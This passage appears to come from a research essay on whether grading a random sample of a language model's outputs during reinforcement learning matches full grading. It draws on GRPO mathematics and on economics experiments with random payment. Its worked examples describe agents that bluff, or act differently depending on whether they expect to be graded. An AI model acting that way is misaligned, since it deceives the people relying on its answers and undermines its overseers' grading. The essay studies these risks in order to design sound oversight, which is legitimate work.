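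It is therefore better to sample prompts and grade all eight answers to each. This is especially easy in mathematics, where one answer key works for all eight. When an expert has to read each answer, a sampled prompt takes eight readings, but these are much more useful than eight readings scattered across different prompts. A trainer who can't grade every answer to a prompt could use another baseline, such as the model's past success rate on that prompt, so that a single graded answer can still train the model.

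### Standard deviations, clipping and the KL penalty

Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the trainer grades a whole group and divides every reward by *p*, the standard deviation grows by the same factor and the correction cancels out. The trainer has to apply the weight 1/*p* after standardizing, to the group's contribution to the update.

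Sampling single answers and counting the rest as zero does more damage, because it changes how much each prompt matters. In very large groups, if the model solves a prompt a fraction *q* of the time, the average update shrinks to

√( *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*) )

of its size under full grading. At *p* = 0.1 that is 30% for a prompt the model solves one time in ten, 23% for one it solves half the time, and 10% for one it solves nine times in ten. Training shifts toward the harder prompts although nobody chose that. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Checking the Checkers* describes, leaves out the division by the standard deviation and so avoids both problems.

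GRPO also clips updates. Trainers often take several steps on one batch of answers, and once an answer has become, say, 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, further steps no longer reinforce it. Clipping has no effect on the first step, so the equivalence holds there. On later steps, an answer with ten times the usual weight reaches the limit sooner and loses some of its extra weight. The proof by Zhu, Ren and colleagues omits clipping on the grounds that it rarely matters with suitable step sizes, but this justification is weaker when sampling makes some steps ten times larger.

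Learning may not require exact equivalence, though. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simplified model, clipping changed the guaranteed speed of training only by a constant factor. But they clipped a different correction, one for answers drawn from an older or different model, and their setting has one correct response per prompt and no reward for a bluff.

Many trainers also apply a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes clipping as a gate on GRPO's update and the KL penalty as an adjustment to its scale. If the trainer grades a tenth of the outputs and doesn't divide by *p*, the average reward signal falls to a tenth while the penalty on all outputs stays the same, which is like making the penalty ten times stronger.

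The effect can be large. With penalty weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of one output over another by *e* raised to the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reward for honesty is 1 higher than for bluffing, β is 0.25, and the reference model is honest half the time. The ideal policy is then honest 98% of the time under full grading, but only 60% of the time at *p* = 0.1 without the correction. A small advantage for honesty is enough to decide a volunteer's choice, but it may hardly change a model that a fixed penalty keeps close to the reference model. Dividing the rewards by *p*, or applying the penalty only to graded outputs, restores the balance between reward and penalty that full grading gives.

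### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists and computer scientists faced the same problem in decision markets, where experts forecast what would happen under each available action and a manager uses the forecasts to choose one. Only the forecasts for the chosen action can be scored. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, which pays nothing if the manager hires B. So the expert has a reason to push the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A, the weaker developer.

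Their solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the expert's score by that chance. If A has only a 5% chance of being hired and the manager does hire A, the score for the forecast about A is multiplied by twenty. On average the expert then earns the same as if the manager could try both developers, so the expert has nothing to gain from swaying the choice. Chen and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting strictly best if some action has no chance of being chosen. As an action's chance approaches zero, the most the manager might have to pay grows without limit. Their result also assumes that experts are indifferent to risk. This is doubtful for people, but it holds for a training update because the update is linear.

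Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used random grading for a different purpose. They wanted a question-answering AI, or oracle, that would have no reason to manipulate its readers. Occasionally, a random draw hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. An oracle that maximizes its expected reward should therefore answer as if nobody will read its answer.

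In a small experiment, they trained such a system, a simple neural network, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only forecasts that nobody read for training. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The error fell to zero on unread forecasts, but not on forecasts that people read. For example, a company on course to earn 6 got a forecast of 6, and then earned 7.8 because people had read it. Training on the sample didn't make the other forecasts accurate, because being read changed the right answer.

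The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version without this gap. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a system that keeps learning while in use, with people labeling a random subset of its cases, drawn after the system has acted. If the system can't predict the draw, its behavior on labeled and unlabeled cases can't differ noticeably, so a system that behaves well on the labeled cases must also behave well on the rest. Christiano thought this precaution was excessive for most purposes and doubted that anyone would need a cryptographically secure random draw.

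The guarantee covers the system's typical behavior after it has learned. A 2019 online post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, warned that a system might perform very badly while still adjusting to new conditions. Low grading rates prolong that period. If a system bluffs in one output in a hundred and the accurate grader checks one output in a hundred, the grader sees a bluff about once in 10,000 outputs.

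Another approach is to train a model to predict the grader's judgments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a learning system's behavior, trained a second network to predict their preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. Such a reward model can score every output after learning from a small number of human judgments. The unbiasedness proof doesn't apply to this method, because the reward for an output that no person has judged is only a prediction, which may be wrong in ways the system can learn to exploit. The proof applies again if people keep grading a random sample and, for each output they grade, the trainer adds the prediction error (the grade minus the prediction), divided by *p*, to the predicted reward.

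### Training with partly labeled rewards

Recent work on partly labeled rewards mostly concerns how to get the best model from a fixed number of labels, which is a slightly different question. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied small decision problems in which the learner could see rewards for only some situations, with the rest set to zero. When the labels were well chosen, the learner behaved nearly as well as possible with far fewer of them than full supervision requires. The most useful labels marked the best path and the ways back to it after a mistake. Choosing situations uniformly at random worked surprisingly well in some cases.

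For language models, the usual approach is to label some problems and give the others a substitute reward. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a mathematics model with correct answers for some problems. For the rest it used majority voting, rewarding an answer if it matched the model's most common answer. When the most common answer is wrong, this teaches the model to be more confident in its mistake, so *TraPO* used an unlabeled problem only if the model's apparent progress on it resembled its progress on the labeled ones.

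With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled problems, their model averaged 42.6% on six sets of mathematics problems. Training on the 1,000 labeled problems alone gave about 39.4%, while the best method without labels reached only 38.3% with 45,000 problems. Simply mixing the two kinds of reward added little. In one test, rewarding confident answers on 3,000 unlabeled problems raised accuracy by 0.6%.

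The model trained on 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems beat one trained with labels on all 45,000. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also reported in *GeoMin* that they beat full supervision with a tenth of the labels. Their method used patterns in the labeled data to judge when the model's own reward was reliable. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) goes further by choosing which problems to label.

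These results show that a small share of labels can be enough for high accuracy. But the methods did better than full grading by selecting their training data, so the results don't confirm the equivalence, which predicts at best the same result as full grading. Accuracy here also meant correct final answers to mathematics problems, and a method could improve those while leaving a model just as likely as before to present a guess as if it were an established result.

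### The conditions for equivalence

Sampled grading gives the same average update as full grading under these conditions:

- Every output has a known chance above zero of reaching the accurate grader. The chance can vary between outputs if the trainer divides by each one's own chance, but nobody can pick outputs by hand.
- The draw comes after the model has finished the output, and the model can't predict it.
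- Graded and ungraded outputs arise in the same circumstances, unlike the read and unread forecasts in the oracle experiment.
- Ungraded outputs either have no effect on the update or earn a proxy reward whose errors the trainer corrects, with weight 1/*p*, on the graded ones.
- The trainer grades all the answers it compares with one another, or takes the baseline from outside the group.
- The weight 1/*p* comes after any division by the standard deviation, and the KL penalty keeps its size relative to the reward.
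- Clipping rarely takes effect. For the whole run to end in the same place, the steps also have to be small and the graded outputs numerous enough for the noise to average out.

Even then, grading a sample has the same effect as full grading by the same grader, including the effect of the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts a certain kind of bluff, both methods will teach the model to produce it.

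## The case that a random draw changes what people choose

A training update averages over the random draw, but a person who knows about the draw may factor it into their choice. They may weigh the possible rewards together with the chance of not being graded, and decide to try a bluff they would avoid if grading were certain. A model that takes the odds of being graded into account could do the same.

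### One large gamble

The economist Charles Holt raised this objection in 1986, in a dispute over experiments on gambling choices. Experimenters offered volunteers two gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many volunteers chose the first gamble but put a higher selling price on the second. This pattern, called preference reversal, seemed to show that people have no consistent ranking of gambles. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, describe replies from Holt, from Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and from Uzi Segal, who all argued that the way experimenters paid volunteers could have produced the pattern.

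Holt assumed that a volunteer treats the whole session as a single gamble and reduces it to an overall chance of each prize. The option they choose in one question is then mixed with their answers to the others. If the volunteer's preferences violate the independence axiom, that mixture can reverse which option they prefer, so the best answer to one question can depend on how many questions there are and how they answer the rest. Someone who would choose the long shot if it were the only question might then choose the likelier prize.

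### An agent who is honest only when the grade is certain

Suppose an agent can answer a question with an honest "I don't know", which the accurate grader always rewards with 3, or with a bluff, which earns 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The agent's utility is equal to the reward, so it breaks the standard theory only in how it treats probabilities. It follows rank-dependent utility, and replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). Tversky and Kahneman proposed a widely used formula for these weights in 1992:

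*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

For a gamble with one prize, the agent multiplies the prize by the weight of its probability. Certainty has a weight of 1, but a probability of 0.8 has a weight of only 0.607. For lower probabilities, the weight falls short of the probability by less, and for very small ones it exceeds the probability.

| | Honest "I don't know" | Bluff |
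|---|---|---|
| Graded for certain | 3 × 1 = 3.00 | 4 × 0.607 = 2.43 |
| Graded half the time, otherwise paid nothing | 3 × 0.421 = 1.26 | 4 × 0.370 = 1.48 |

The agent is honest if the grader is certain to check, and bluffs if the grader checks half the time. Checking half the time halves the chance of each reward, from 1 to 0.5 for honesty and from 0.8 to 0.4 for bluffing. The reward for a successful bluff is a third larger, so the agent bluffs whenever it gives the bluff's chance of reward more than three quarters of the weight it gives honesty's. That share is 61% when the grader is certain to check but 88% when the grader checks half the time, because the agent sees little difference between 0.4 and 0.5.

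This agent is honest only if the grader checks at least about 93% of outputs, so the problem isn't specific to a grading rate of one half. Even at 90%, bluffing is slightly better for the agent than honesty, by 2.19 to 2.14.

The bluff also has a higher average reward than honesty, 3.2 against 3, even when grading is certain. An agent that maximized its average reward would therefore bluff at any grading rate, and a policy gradient would train a model to do the same. This agent was honest when grading was certain only because it gives certainty extra weight. Raising the honest reward to 3.6 would keep it honest at every grading rate. If the honest reward were 4 or more, the bluff could never earn more than honesty, and no agent that prefers better chances of better rewards would choose it.

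### The Allais paradox

The agent's switch is an example of the Allais paradox, named after Maurice Allais, who used random payment himself. In 1953 he described pairs of choices in which reasonable people seem to violate independence. This version, called the common ratio effect, occurs when someone changes their choice after the experimenter multiplies the chance of every prize by the same factor and assigns the remaining probability to a payoff of zero.

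Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, tested whether people choose differently when the chances of winning all shrink by the same proportion. Volunteers chose between $6 for certain and an 80% chance of $10. A second choice cut both chances to a quarter of their size, offering a 25% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10. Someone who follows expected utility theory takes the $6 option both times or the $10 option both times. Asking both questions and paying for one at random complicates the test, because some volunteers may multiply the chance that a question is drawn by the chances within it. For them, the draw shrinks the probabilities again.

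*A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (Jain and Nielsen, 2024) used gambles from across the whole range of probabilities and found that the reverse of the paradox was much more common. People who show this reverse pattern like a sure thing less than their other choices imply. If they treat the draw and the gamble as a single gamble with combined probabilities, sampled grading could make them more honest, since they might bluff when the grade is certain and give the safe answer when it isn't. Holt showed that the draw can change the answer, but the direction of the change depends on the person and the rewards.

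### When the other answers matter

The example above pays nothing if the grader doesn't check. In the economists' lottery, another decision pays instead, which changes the result for the same agent. Suppose a coin decides which of two questions counts. If the agent is honest on one and bluffs on the other, it gets at least 3 with probability 0.9, and an extra 1 with probability 0.4. Under rank-dependent utility, this is worth 3 × *w*(0.9) + 1 × *w*(0.4), or about 2.51.

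| If the coin picks the other question, the agent gets | Honest on this question | Bluff on this question |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| 3 for certain | 3.00 | 2.51 |
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 2.51 | 2.43 |

The agent bluffs only in the first row. When it can answer both questions honestly, it does, because it values certainty and honest answers earn it 3 whichever way the coin falls. It loses that certainty if ungraded outputs earn nothing. So if people are like this agent, evidence that they answer truthfully when one decision is always paid would not show that they stay honest when most outputs earn nothing.

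The economists' lottery can still distort other agents' answers. Cox and colleagues consider someone choosing between $30 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. This person's utility is the square root of the dollars earned, and they weight each probability by raising it to the power 0.9. The sure $30 has a value of 5.48 and the gamble 5.36, so the person takes the $30 if this is their only decision.

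Now the experimenter asks the same question twice and tosses a coin to decide which answer counts. Taking the $30 both times is still worth 5.48. Taking the $30 once and the gamble once gives a quarter chance of $100, a half chance of $30 and a quarter chance of nothing, which is worth 5.53. The person therefore gives two different answers to the same question. Keeping the second question secret until they have answered the first doesn't prevent this. They take the $30 the first time, which is what they really prefer, and then do better by choosing the gamble the second time.

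### Dropping reduction

Segal gets a different result by dropping reduction. In his theory, as in some that Healy lists, a person first replaces each gamble the draw could select with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would accept for it. The agent in the worked example would replace the bluff with a sure 2.43. At a grading rate of one half, it would compare 3 × 0.421 = 1.26 for honesty with 2.43 × 0.421 = 1.02 for the bluff, and stay honest.

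This agent isolates, although it has the same decision weights as the one that bluffed. It violates expected utility on plain gambles, but it doesn't work out the overall probabilities of a compound one. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, calls this way of replacing gambles compound independence. Reduction and compound independence together imply expected utility, given a technical condition called continuity, but each by itself is compatible with every ranking of plain gambles.

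An experimenter therefore can't tell whether random payment will distort people's answers just from seeing the Allais pattern in them, because that depends on how people treat the draw. Someone who would take the $6 in Cox and colleagues' first choice and the chance of $10 in the second might reduce the draw and the choices to a single lottery, in which case the draw can change their answers, or might use certainty equivalents, in which case it can't.

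Azrieli, Chambers and Healy's theorem doesn't contradict Holt, because it assumes statewise monotonicity, which the agent that bluffs at even odds violates. When grading is certain, the agent prefers a sure 3 to the bluff. But when a coin decides whether it is graded, it chooses "the bluff on heads, nothing on tails" over "3 on heads, nothing on tails", even though the option it chooses is worse on heads and the same on tails. It does this because it combines the odds of the coin and the bluff and judges the result as a single lottery. Holt's objection assumes that people choose this way, which the defense of random payment rules out by assuming monotonicity across the draw.

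### Why prices are harder to get right

In *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, Karni and Safra (1987) applied a similar argument to the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method of asking for a price. They proved, assuming reduction, that the method elicits a person's true certainty equivalents of gambles if and only if the person's preferences satisfy expected utility. Loomes and colleagues explain that, for each theory the proof covers that violates independence, there is some pair of gambles that the person would rank one way by preference and the other way by price.

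Suppose the agent from the worked example owns a ticket for the bluff's payoff, 4 with probability 0.8, which it values at 2.43. It names a selling price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random between 0 and 4. Its best price is about 2.94. A higher price makes the agent more likely to keep the ticket and play the gamble, but because the offer is random, a lower price wouldn't give it a sure payoff either. The agent would take a sure 2.50 over the ticket, yet it prices the ticket above 2.50, which is a preference reversal.

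For prices, dropping reduction isn't enough to make people state their true price. Segal suggested that a person might divide the procedure into stages differently from the experimenter. In the first stage, they learn whether the offer is below their stated price. If it is, they play the gamble, and if it isn't, a second stage determines the exact offer. If they replace that second stage with its certainty equivalent, raising their price also raises the value of the second stage, since only higher offers remain in it. With the same decision weights, the agent's best price is then about 3.1, further from the true price of 2.43 than before. The theorem from monotonicity would give 2.43, but only for someone who considers each possible offer separately.

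Keller, Segal and Wang tested Karni and Safra's interpretation against Segal's in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories* (1993) and found that Segal's fit their data better. Karni and Safra had claimed in an earlier working paper, *"Preference Reversal" and the Theory of Choice Under Risk* (1984), that no experiment could overcome the difficulty. That claim is too strong if people don't reduce compound lotteries, because asking for plain choices and paying for one at random then works.

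These theories explain little of the behavior that prompted them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that violations of independence or reduction could not adequately account for the reversals. They found that the reversals came mainly from people overpricing long shots, because people give more weight to the size of the prize when naming a price than when choosing. Loomes and colleagues add that similar reversals had appeared in experiments that paid nothing for the answers, where the payment method can't have been responsible. The logical objection to random payment remains, but preference reversals are poor evidence that people reason as these theories assume.

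### Hedging against unknown odds

The argument takes a different form when people don't know the odds, a situation economists call ambiguity. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. To measure this preference, an experimenter may ask about a bet on red and then a bet on black, and toss a coin to decide which bet counts.

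Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, explain why the coin can change what a volunteer chooses. If the volunteer takes the unknown urn both times, then whatever ball comes out, the coin has an even chance of picking the bet that wins. The two bets together therefore have a known 50% chance of winning, the same as two bets on the known urn, so a volunteer who dislikes unknown odds no longer has a reason to avoid the unknown urn. Howard Raiffa made the same argument against Ellsberg's volunteers in 1961, pointing out that they could have tossed a coin themselves to decide which color to bet on. With random payment, the coin that selects which bet to pay has the same effect.

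Raiffa thought that people who understood this would stop minding ambiguity. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) report evidence against that in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. Their volunteers didn't fully understand the decision they faced, but explaining it more clearly moved their choices toward ambiguity aversion.

*Randomization Devices and the Elicitation of Ambiguity-Averse Preferences* (Bade, 2015) gives an example in which the hedge makes a false answer strictly better. An urn holds 30 blue balls and 60 that are green or red in an unknown mix. A winning bet on blue pays 5 units of utility, and a winning bet on green or on red pays 9. The volunteer thinks the chance of green is either 1/9 or 5/9, which makes the chance of red 5/9 or 1/9, and judges each plan by its worst case. A bet on blue is worth 5 × 1/3 = 5/3, because the chance of blue is known. A bet on green alone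 or red alone is worth 9 × 1/9 = 1.

If a coin lands heads, the volunteer gets their choice between blue and green, and if it lands tails, their choice between blue and red. The truthful plan is to choose blue both times, which is worth 5/3. Choosing green and red is worth

½ × 9 × P(green) + ½ × 9 × P(red) = ½ × 9 × ⅔ = 3

whatever the mix in the urn. The volunteer does better by giving two answers that are both false. Bade proved that in the two leading theories of ambiguity aversion, every ambiguity-averse person must reverse a preference in some experiment of this kind, provided the random draw is independent of the uncertain events. She assumed that people satisfy expected utility when the odds are known, so this objection doesn't need the Allais paradox.

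Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *Unintended hedging in ambiguity experiments*, warned that experimenters could misclassify ambiguity-averse volunteers for this reason. Baillon and colleagues show how large the mistake could be when volunteers state a probability for each bet. Someone who thinks the chance of red is between 30% and 60%, and who judges each bet by its worst case, should value the bet on red like a 30% chance of winning and the bet on black like a 40% chance. If a coin flip determines which of the two reports counts, their best answer is 50% for each. An experimenter would then see ordinary beliefs and no sign of ambiguity aversion.

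A similar hedge could turn honest outputs into bluffs. Suppose an agent answers the same yes-or-no question twice, and a coin flip determines which answer is graded. A confident right answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The agent thinks the chance that "yes" is right is between 30% and 70%, and it too judges each option by its worst case. If it were asked only once, it would say "I don't know", because either confident answer is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. When asked twice, it can confidently answer "yes" once and "no" once. Exactly one of those answers is right, so it has an even chance of earning 1, which is worth 0.5.

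Full grading doesn't remove this hedge. If the grader scores both answers, a confident "yes" and a confident "no" together earn exactly 1, while two honest answers earn 0.8. The agent bluffs because it can hedge across two outputs that depend on the same unknown fact, and it can do that whether the grader checks one output or both. Ambiguity is therefore a reason not to assume that people isolate, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer full grading to a sample.

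The hedge also depends on how people order the two kinds of uncertainty. It works for someone who sees the urn as settled before the coin is tossed, or who considers the two orders equivalent. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy treat that equivalence as another form of reduction, and note that anyone who accepts it along with statewise monotonicity can't be ambiguity-averse. Someone who considers the coin first and then assumes the worst case for each side gets no benefit from hedging. In Bade's example, that person would imagine few green balls if the coin landed heads and few red balls if it landed tails. Green and red would then be worth only 1, and the person would again prefer blue.

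Baillon and colleagues therefore recommend making the random draw before the volunteer chooses anything or anyone draws a ball. An experimenter could seal the selected question in an envelope, so that the volunteer still has to answer every question. This restores truthful answers if volunteers think of the random draw as coming first. Bade doubted that an experimenter could ever confirm that they do.

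## Whether people treat each decision as if it were the only one

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a two-stage game. The game had a 75% chance of ending after the first stage, with the player winning nothing. Players who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Of the 141 people who answered, 78% chose the certain 3,000.

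The agent in the previous section chose between a sure 3 for honesty and an 80% chance of 4 for a bluff. If the grader checks one output in four and the rest earn nothing, that agent multiplies the chances, compares a 25% chance of 3 with a 20% chance of 4, and bluffs. Kahneman and Tversky gave people almost the same choice. When they stated the combined odds, 65% of people preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. But when they presented the same odds in two stages, most people ignored the first stage and chose like people who saw only the second, 80% of whom took the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect.

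Because the money was imaginary, later researchers tested what people do when a random draw decides their actual pay. The usual test compares two groups. One group makes a single decision that is certain to count. The other makes the same decision along with several more, and the experimenter pays for one chosen at random. If people treat each decision as if it were the only one, both groups should choose alike on the decision they share.

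### The early tests with real money

Most early tests found no serious distortion. In 1989, Colin Camerer had volunteers make thirteen choices between gambles, drew one at random to pay out, and let them change that choice. Only two of 80 did. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, point out that showing people an earlier choice and asking if they want to change it encourages them to keep it. When Camerer repeated a question within the session, people gave the same answer only 68.4% of the time.

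In 1991, Starmer and Sugden compared a group under random payment with a group who answered many questions for imaginary money and then one for real money. The volunteers clearly weren't treating the whole session as one large gamble, but the direct test for influence between questions was borderline (p = 0.051), as Cox and colleagues note. In 1997, Beattie and Loomes made a cleaner comparison, with a group who faced only one question, and found a significant difference on one of four problems. In 1998, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden ran a test in which everyone saw the same questions and only the payment rule differed. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions* (2018), count that test as showing no significant violation.

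In 2005, Hey and Lee tested three assumptions about how each volunteer made 30 choices: that people considered each choice separately, that they considered all 30 together, or that they combined each new choice with the ones before it. The first assumption predicted the choices best. However, Hey and Lee paid only one of their 179 volunteers, for one of that person's 30 choices, so any given answer had a one-in-5,370 chance of paying. Volunteers therefore had little reason to do the hard work of figuring out how 30 gambles combine.

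Cox and colleagues object more generally to this group of studies. Evidence that people don't combine all their choices into one gamble doesn't show that they treat each choice in isolation, because one choice can affect another in many less calculated ways.

Laury's *Pay One or Pay All* tested whether people mentally shrink the stakes when only one decision will pay. Three groups made ten choices each. One was paid for all ten, another for one, and the third for one at ten times the stakes. Raising the stakes changed people's choices significantly, but paying for one choice instead of all ten at the same low stakes did not. If people had been dividing the stakes by ten, the two low-stakes groups should have differed the way the low- and high-stakes groups did. The experiment is also closer than most to comparing sampled with full grading, because both low-stakes groups made ten choices and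 differed only in how many paid.

### Payment rules that changed people's choices

The most detailed evidence against isolation comes from Cox and colleagues, who gave 506 volunteers the same five choices under eight payment rules. Each choice was between a safer and a riskier gamble, and in two of them the safer option was a guaranteed amount of money.

| Payment rule | Volunteers | Safer choices |
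|---|---|---|
| One choice only, certain to pay | 231 | 28.6% |
| One of five pays at random; each choice appears only when its turn comes | 40 | 44.5% |
| One of five pays at random; all five visible from the start | 40 | 38.5% |
| One of five pays at random; each gamble played out before the next choice | 40 | 25.0% |
| All five pay, each one immediately | 39 | 22.1% |
| All five pay at the end, with separate draws | 38 | 42.6% |
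| All five pay at the end, with one draw for all | 38 | 35.3% |
| As above, with payments divided by five | 40 | 35.0% |

Under the two usual forms of random payment, people chose the safer option 10 to 16 percentage points more often than people with a single choice. The gap was wider for some pairs of options. When the choice was between $6 for certain and an 80% chance of $10, 15.5% of people making only that decision took the $6, compared with 45% and 50% in the two randomly paid groups. With 40 people in a group, each of the last two figures could be off by about 15 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

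Unlike the agent in the previous section, these volunteers became more cautious when a random draw decided which of their choices would be paid. If a bluff is a gamble on the grader's verdict, this caution would make people more honest.

The oddest result came from people who saw each choice only when its turn came. On their first choice, they differed from the single-choice group only in knowing that more choices would follow and that one would be drawn for payment. Cox and colleagues estimate that this knowledge made them 27 percentage points more likely to choose the safer option. People who could see all five choices in advance did not differ significantly from the single-choice group on their first choice. Cox and colleagues suggest that not knowing what was coming made people behave as if they were more averse to risk.

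The random draw doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The bottom three rows of the table show that paying for every choice at the end, with no draw, also made people more cautious, by 6 to 14 points. Cox and colleagues also had another 77 volunteers make four choices for imaginary money and then one for real money. Brown and Healy report no significant difference between that group and the random-payment group. So some of the gap seems to come from facing several decisions, which a person would also do under full grading.

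Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated part of the experiment online with 610 people and prizes a quarter of the size. They didn't include a group that made only one choice, so they could compare random payment only with full payment. Overall, people chose the safer option 42.4% of the time when one choice was paid, and 43.8% and 47.3% under two versions of full payment, in which every choice was paid but the payments were divided by five. The difference was clearest in two pairs where neither option had a guaranteed payoff, with 23.5% of choices safe under random payment and 33.0% and 35.6% under the two versions of full payment. Drichoutis and colleagues think the smaller groups in the original experiment partly explain why its results varied more.

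Harrison and Swarthout compared people who made one choice with people who made 30 and were paid for one of them. They found similar estimates for the two groups when they fitted expected utility to the choices, but significantly different estimates when they fitted rank-dependent utility. A researcher studying how people weigh probabilities could therefore get a different answer depending on the payment rule.

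### Adding a second choice to change the first

Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt tried to make isolation fail in *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice Problems, the Isolation Hypothesis and Random Incentive Mechanisms*. They asked students at the University of Kiel to choose between €4 for certain and a coin flip for €10. When that was the only decision, 82.8% took the coin flip.

Other students also had to choose between €3 for certain and a coin flip for €12, and a separate coin toss decided which of their two choices would be paid. The new pair makes the original €10 gamble look worse beside €12, and the original sure €4 look better beside €3. The share taking the €10 gamble fell to 51.9% when the new pair came first and to 59.3% when it came second, which suggests that some students did not treat each choice as if it were the only one.

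A pair designed to push people the other way, €5 for certain or a coin flip for €8, had no significant effect, perhaps because so many people were already gambling. So the experimenters repeated the experiment with each sure sum raised by €1. This time, only 31.1% of people with a single choice gambled. Adding the pair that made the gamble look better raised this to 52.6% or 43.1%, depending on the order. Across both experiments, with 581 participants in total, four of the eight comparisons with the single-choice group showed a difference, one of them significant only at the 10% level.

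These effects are large, but Brown and Healy argue that they don't isolate the effect of the random draw. Shoppers tend to find a product more attractive when a slightly worse version sits next to it, and the second pair may have similarly changed what the students wanted. If so, the students answered truthfully according to their new preferences, and paying for both choices wouldn't have restored their old ones. Either way, people didn't treat each decision as if it were the only one, but this counts against sampling in particular only if the draw caused it.

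### Lists and separate screens

Many experiments present choices as a list, with one option fixed and the other improving from row to row. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in 2019 that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list than when it appeared alone.

Brown and Healy designed an experiment to separate the effect of presenting choices in a list from the effect of drawing one at random for payment. Each of the list's 20 rows offered a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option was always an even chance of $10 or $5. The risky option paid $15 or nothing, with the chance of $15 rising from 5% in the first row to 100% in the last. One group knew they would be paid for a randomly chosen row. Another group filled in the same list but knew they would be paid only for row 14, where the risky option had a 70% chance of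 $15. Each group had 60 to 63 people. Because both groups saw the same screen, any difference in their row 14 choices had to come from the payment rule.

The two groups' answers to the same question differed significantly at the 5% level, and random payment made people more cautious, as it had for Cox and colleagues. Brown and Healy then ran both versions again with the rows in random order, each on its own screen. This time the groups' answers didn't differ significantly (p = 0.697).

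Brown and Healy suspect that a list encourages people to combine the decisions. Someone looking at 20 ordered rows may decide where to switch from safe to risky instead of choosing the option they prefer in each row. That turns the list into a single problem, and the objections based on reduction then apply. Separate screens make it harder to see the decisions as one problem. Brown and Healy also found that this explanation fits the earlier tests that had separated the effect of the draw from the effect of seeing more choices. The only failure among those tests, in Starmer and Sugden's experiment, came from a list.

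People gave more inconsistent answers when the choices appeared on separate screens than when they appeared in a list, switching back and forth between the safe and risky options. Other researchers had treated this as a reason to use lists. Brown and Healy think the inconsistency is real and that lists hide it.

The result for separate screens is weaker evidence than the result for lists. With about 60 people in each group and choices split evenly, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 18 percentage points, so a moderate distortion could easily have gone unnoticed.

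Freeman and Mayraz (2019) found that presenting choices in a list can change what people choose, even without random payment. People took more risks when a choice was in a list than when they saw it alone, even when they knew in advance which choice would pay. Brown and Healy found weak evidence of the same effect: showing people the whole list made them somewhat less cautious in row 14, while random payment made them more cautious. The two effects almost canceled out, so an experimenter who compared a randomly paid list with a single choice could have wrongly concluded that neither the list nor the random payment affected choices.

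### A larger test with separate decisions

Calford and Chakraborty's experiment used separate presentation and had 1,003 online participants, far more than most earlier tests. In Part A, people made a series of choices, one of which would pay if the experimenters drew Part A. Part B repeated one of those questions, and the answer was certain to pay if they drew Part B. Participants learned which part would pay before they started Part B, but not that its question was a repeat. Calford and Chakraborty could then compare each person's answers to the same question with and without uncertainty about whether it would pay.

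They tested four questions this way. The first offered $5 for certain or an 80% chance of $7. The second added a first stage to both options, with a 75% chance of ending there with nothing, as in Kahneman and Tversky's game but with real money. The third combined the chances from both stages, offering a 25% chance of $5 or a 20% chance of $7. The fourth, which didn't involve risk preferences, asked people which of two pictures had more black dots and paid $6 for a correct answer or $1 for a wrong one.

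Random payment changed the overall pattern of answers to two of the four questions. It also changed the relationship between answers in five of the six possible pairs of questions. Most earlier tests couldn't have detected this second kind of distortion, because each person in their single-choice groups answered only one paid question.

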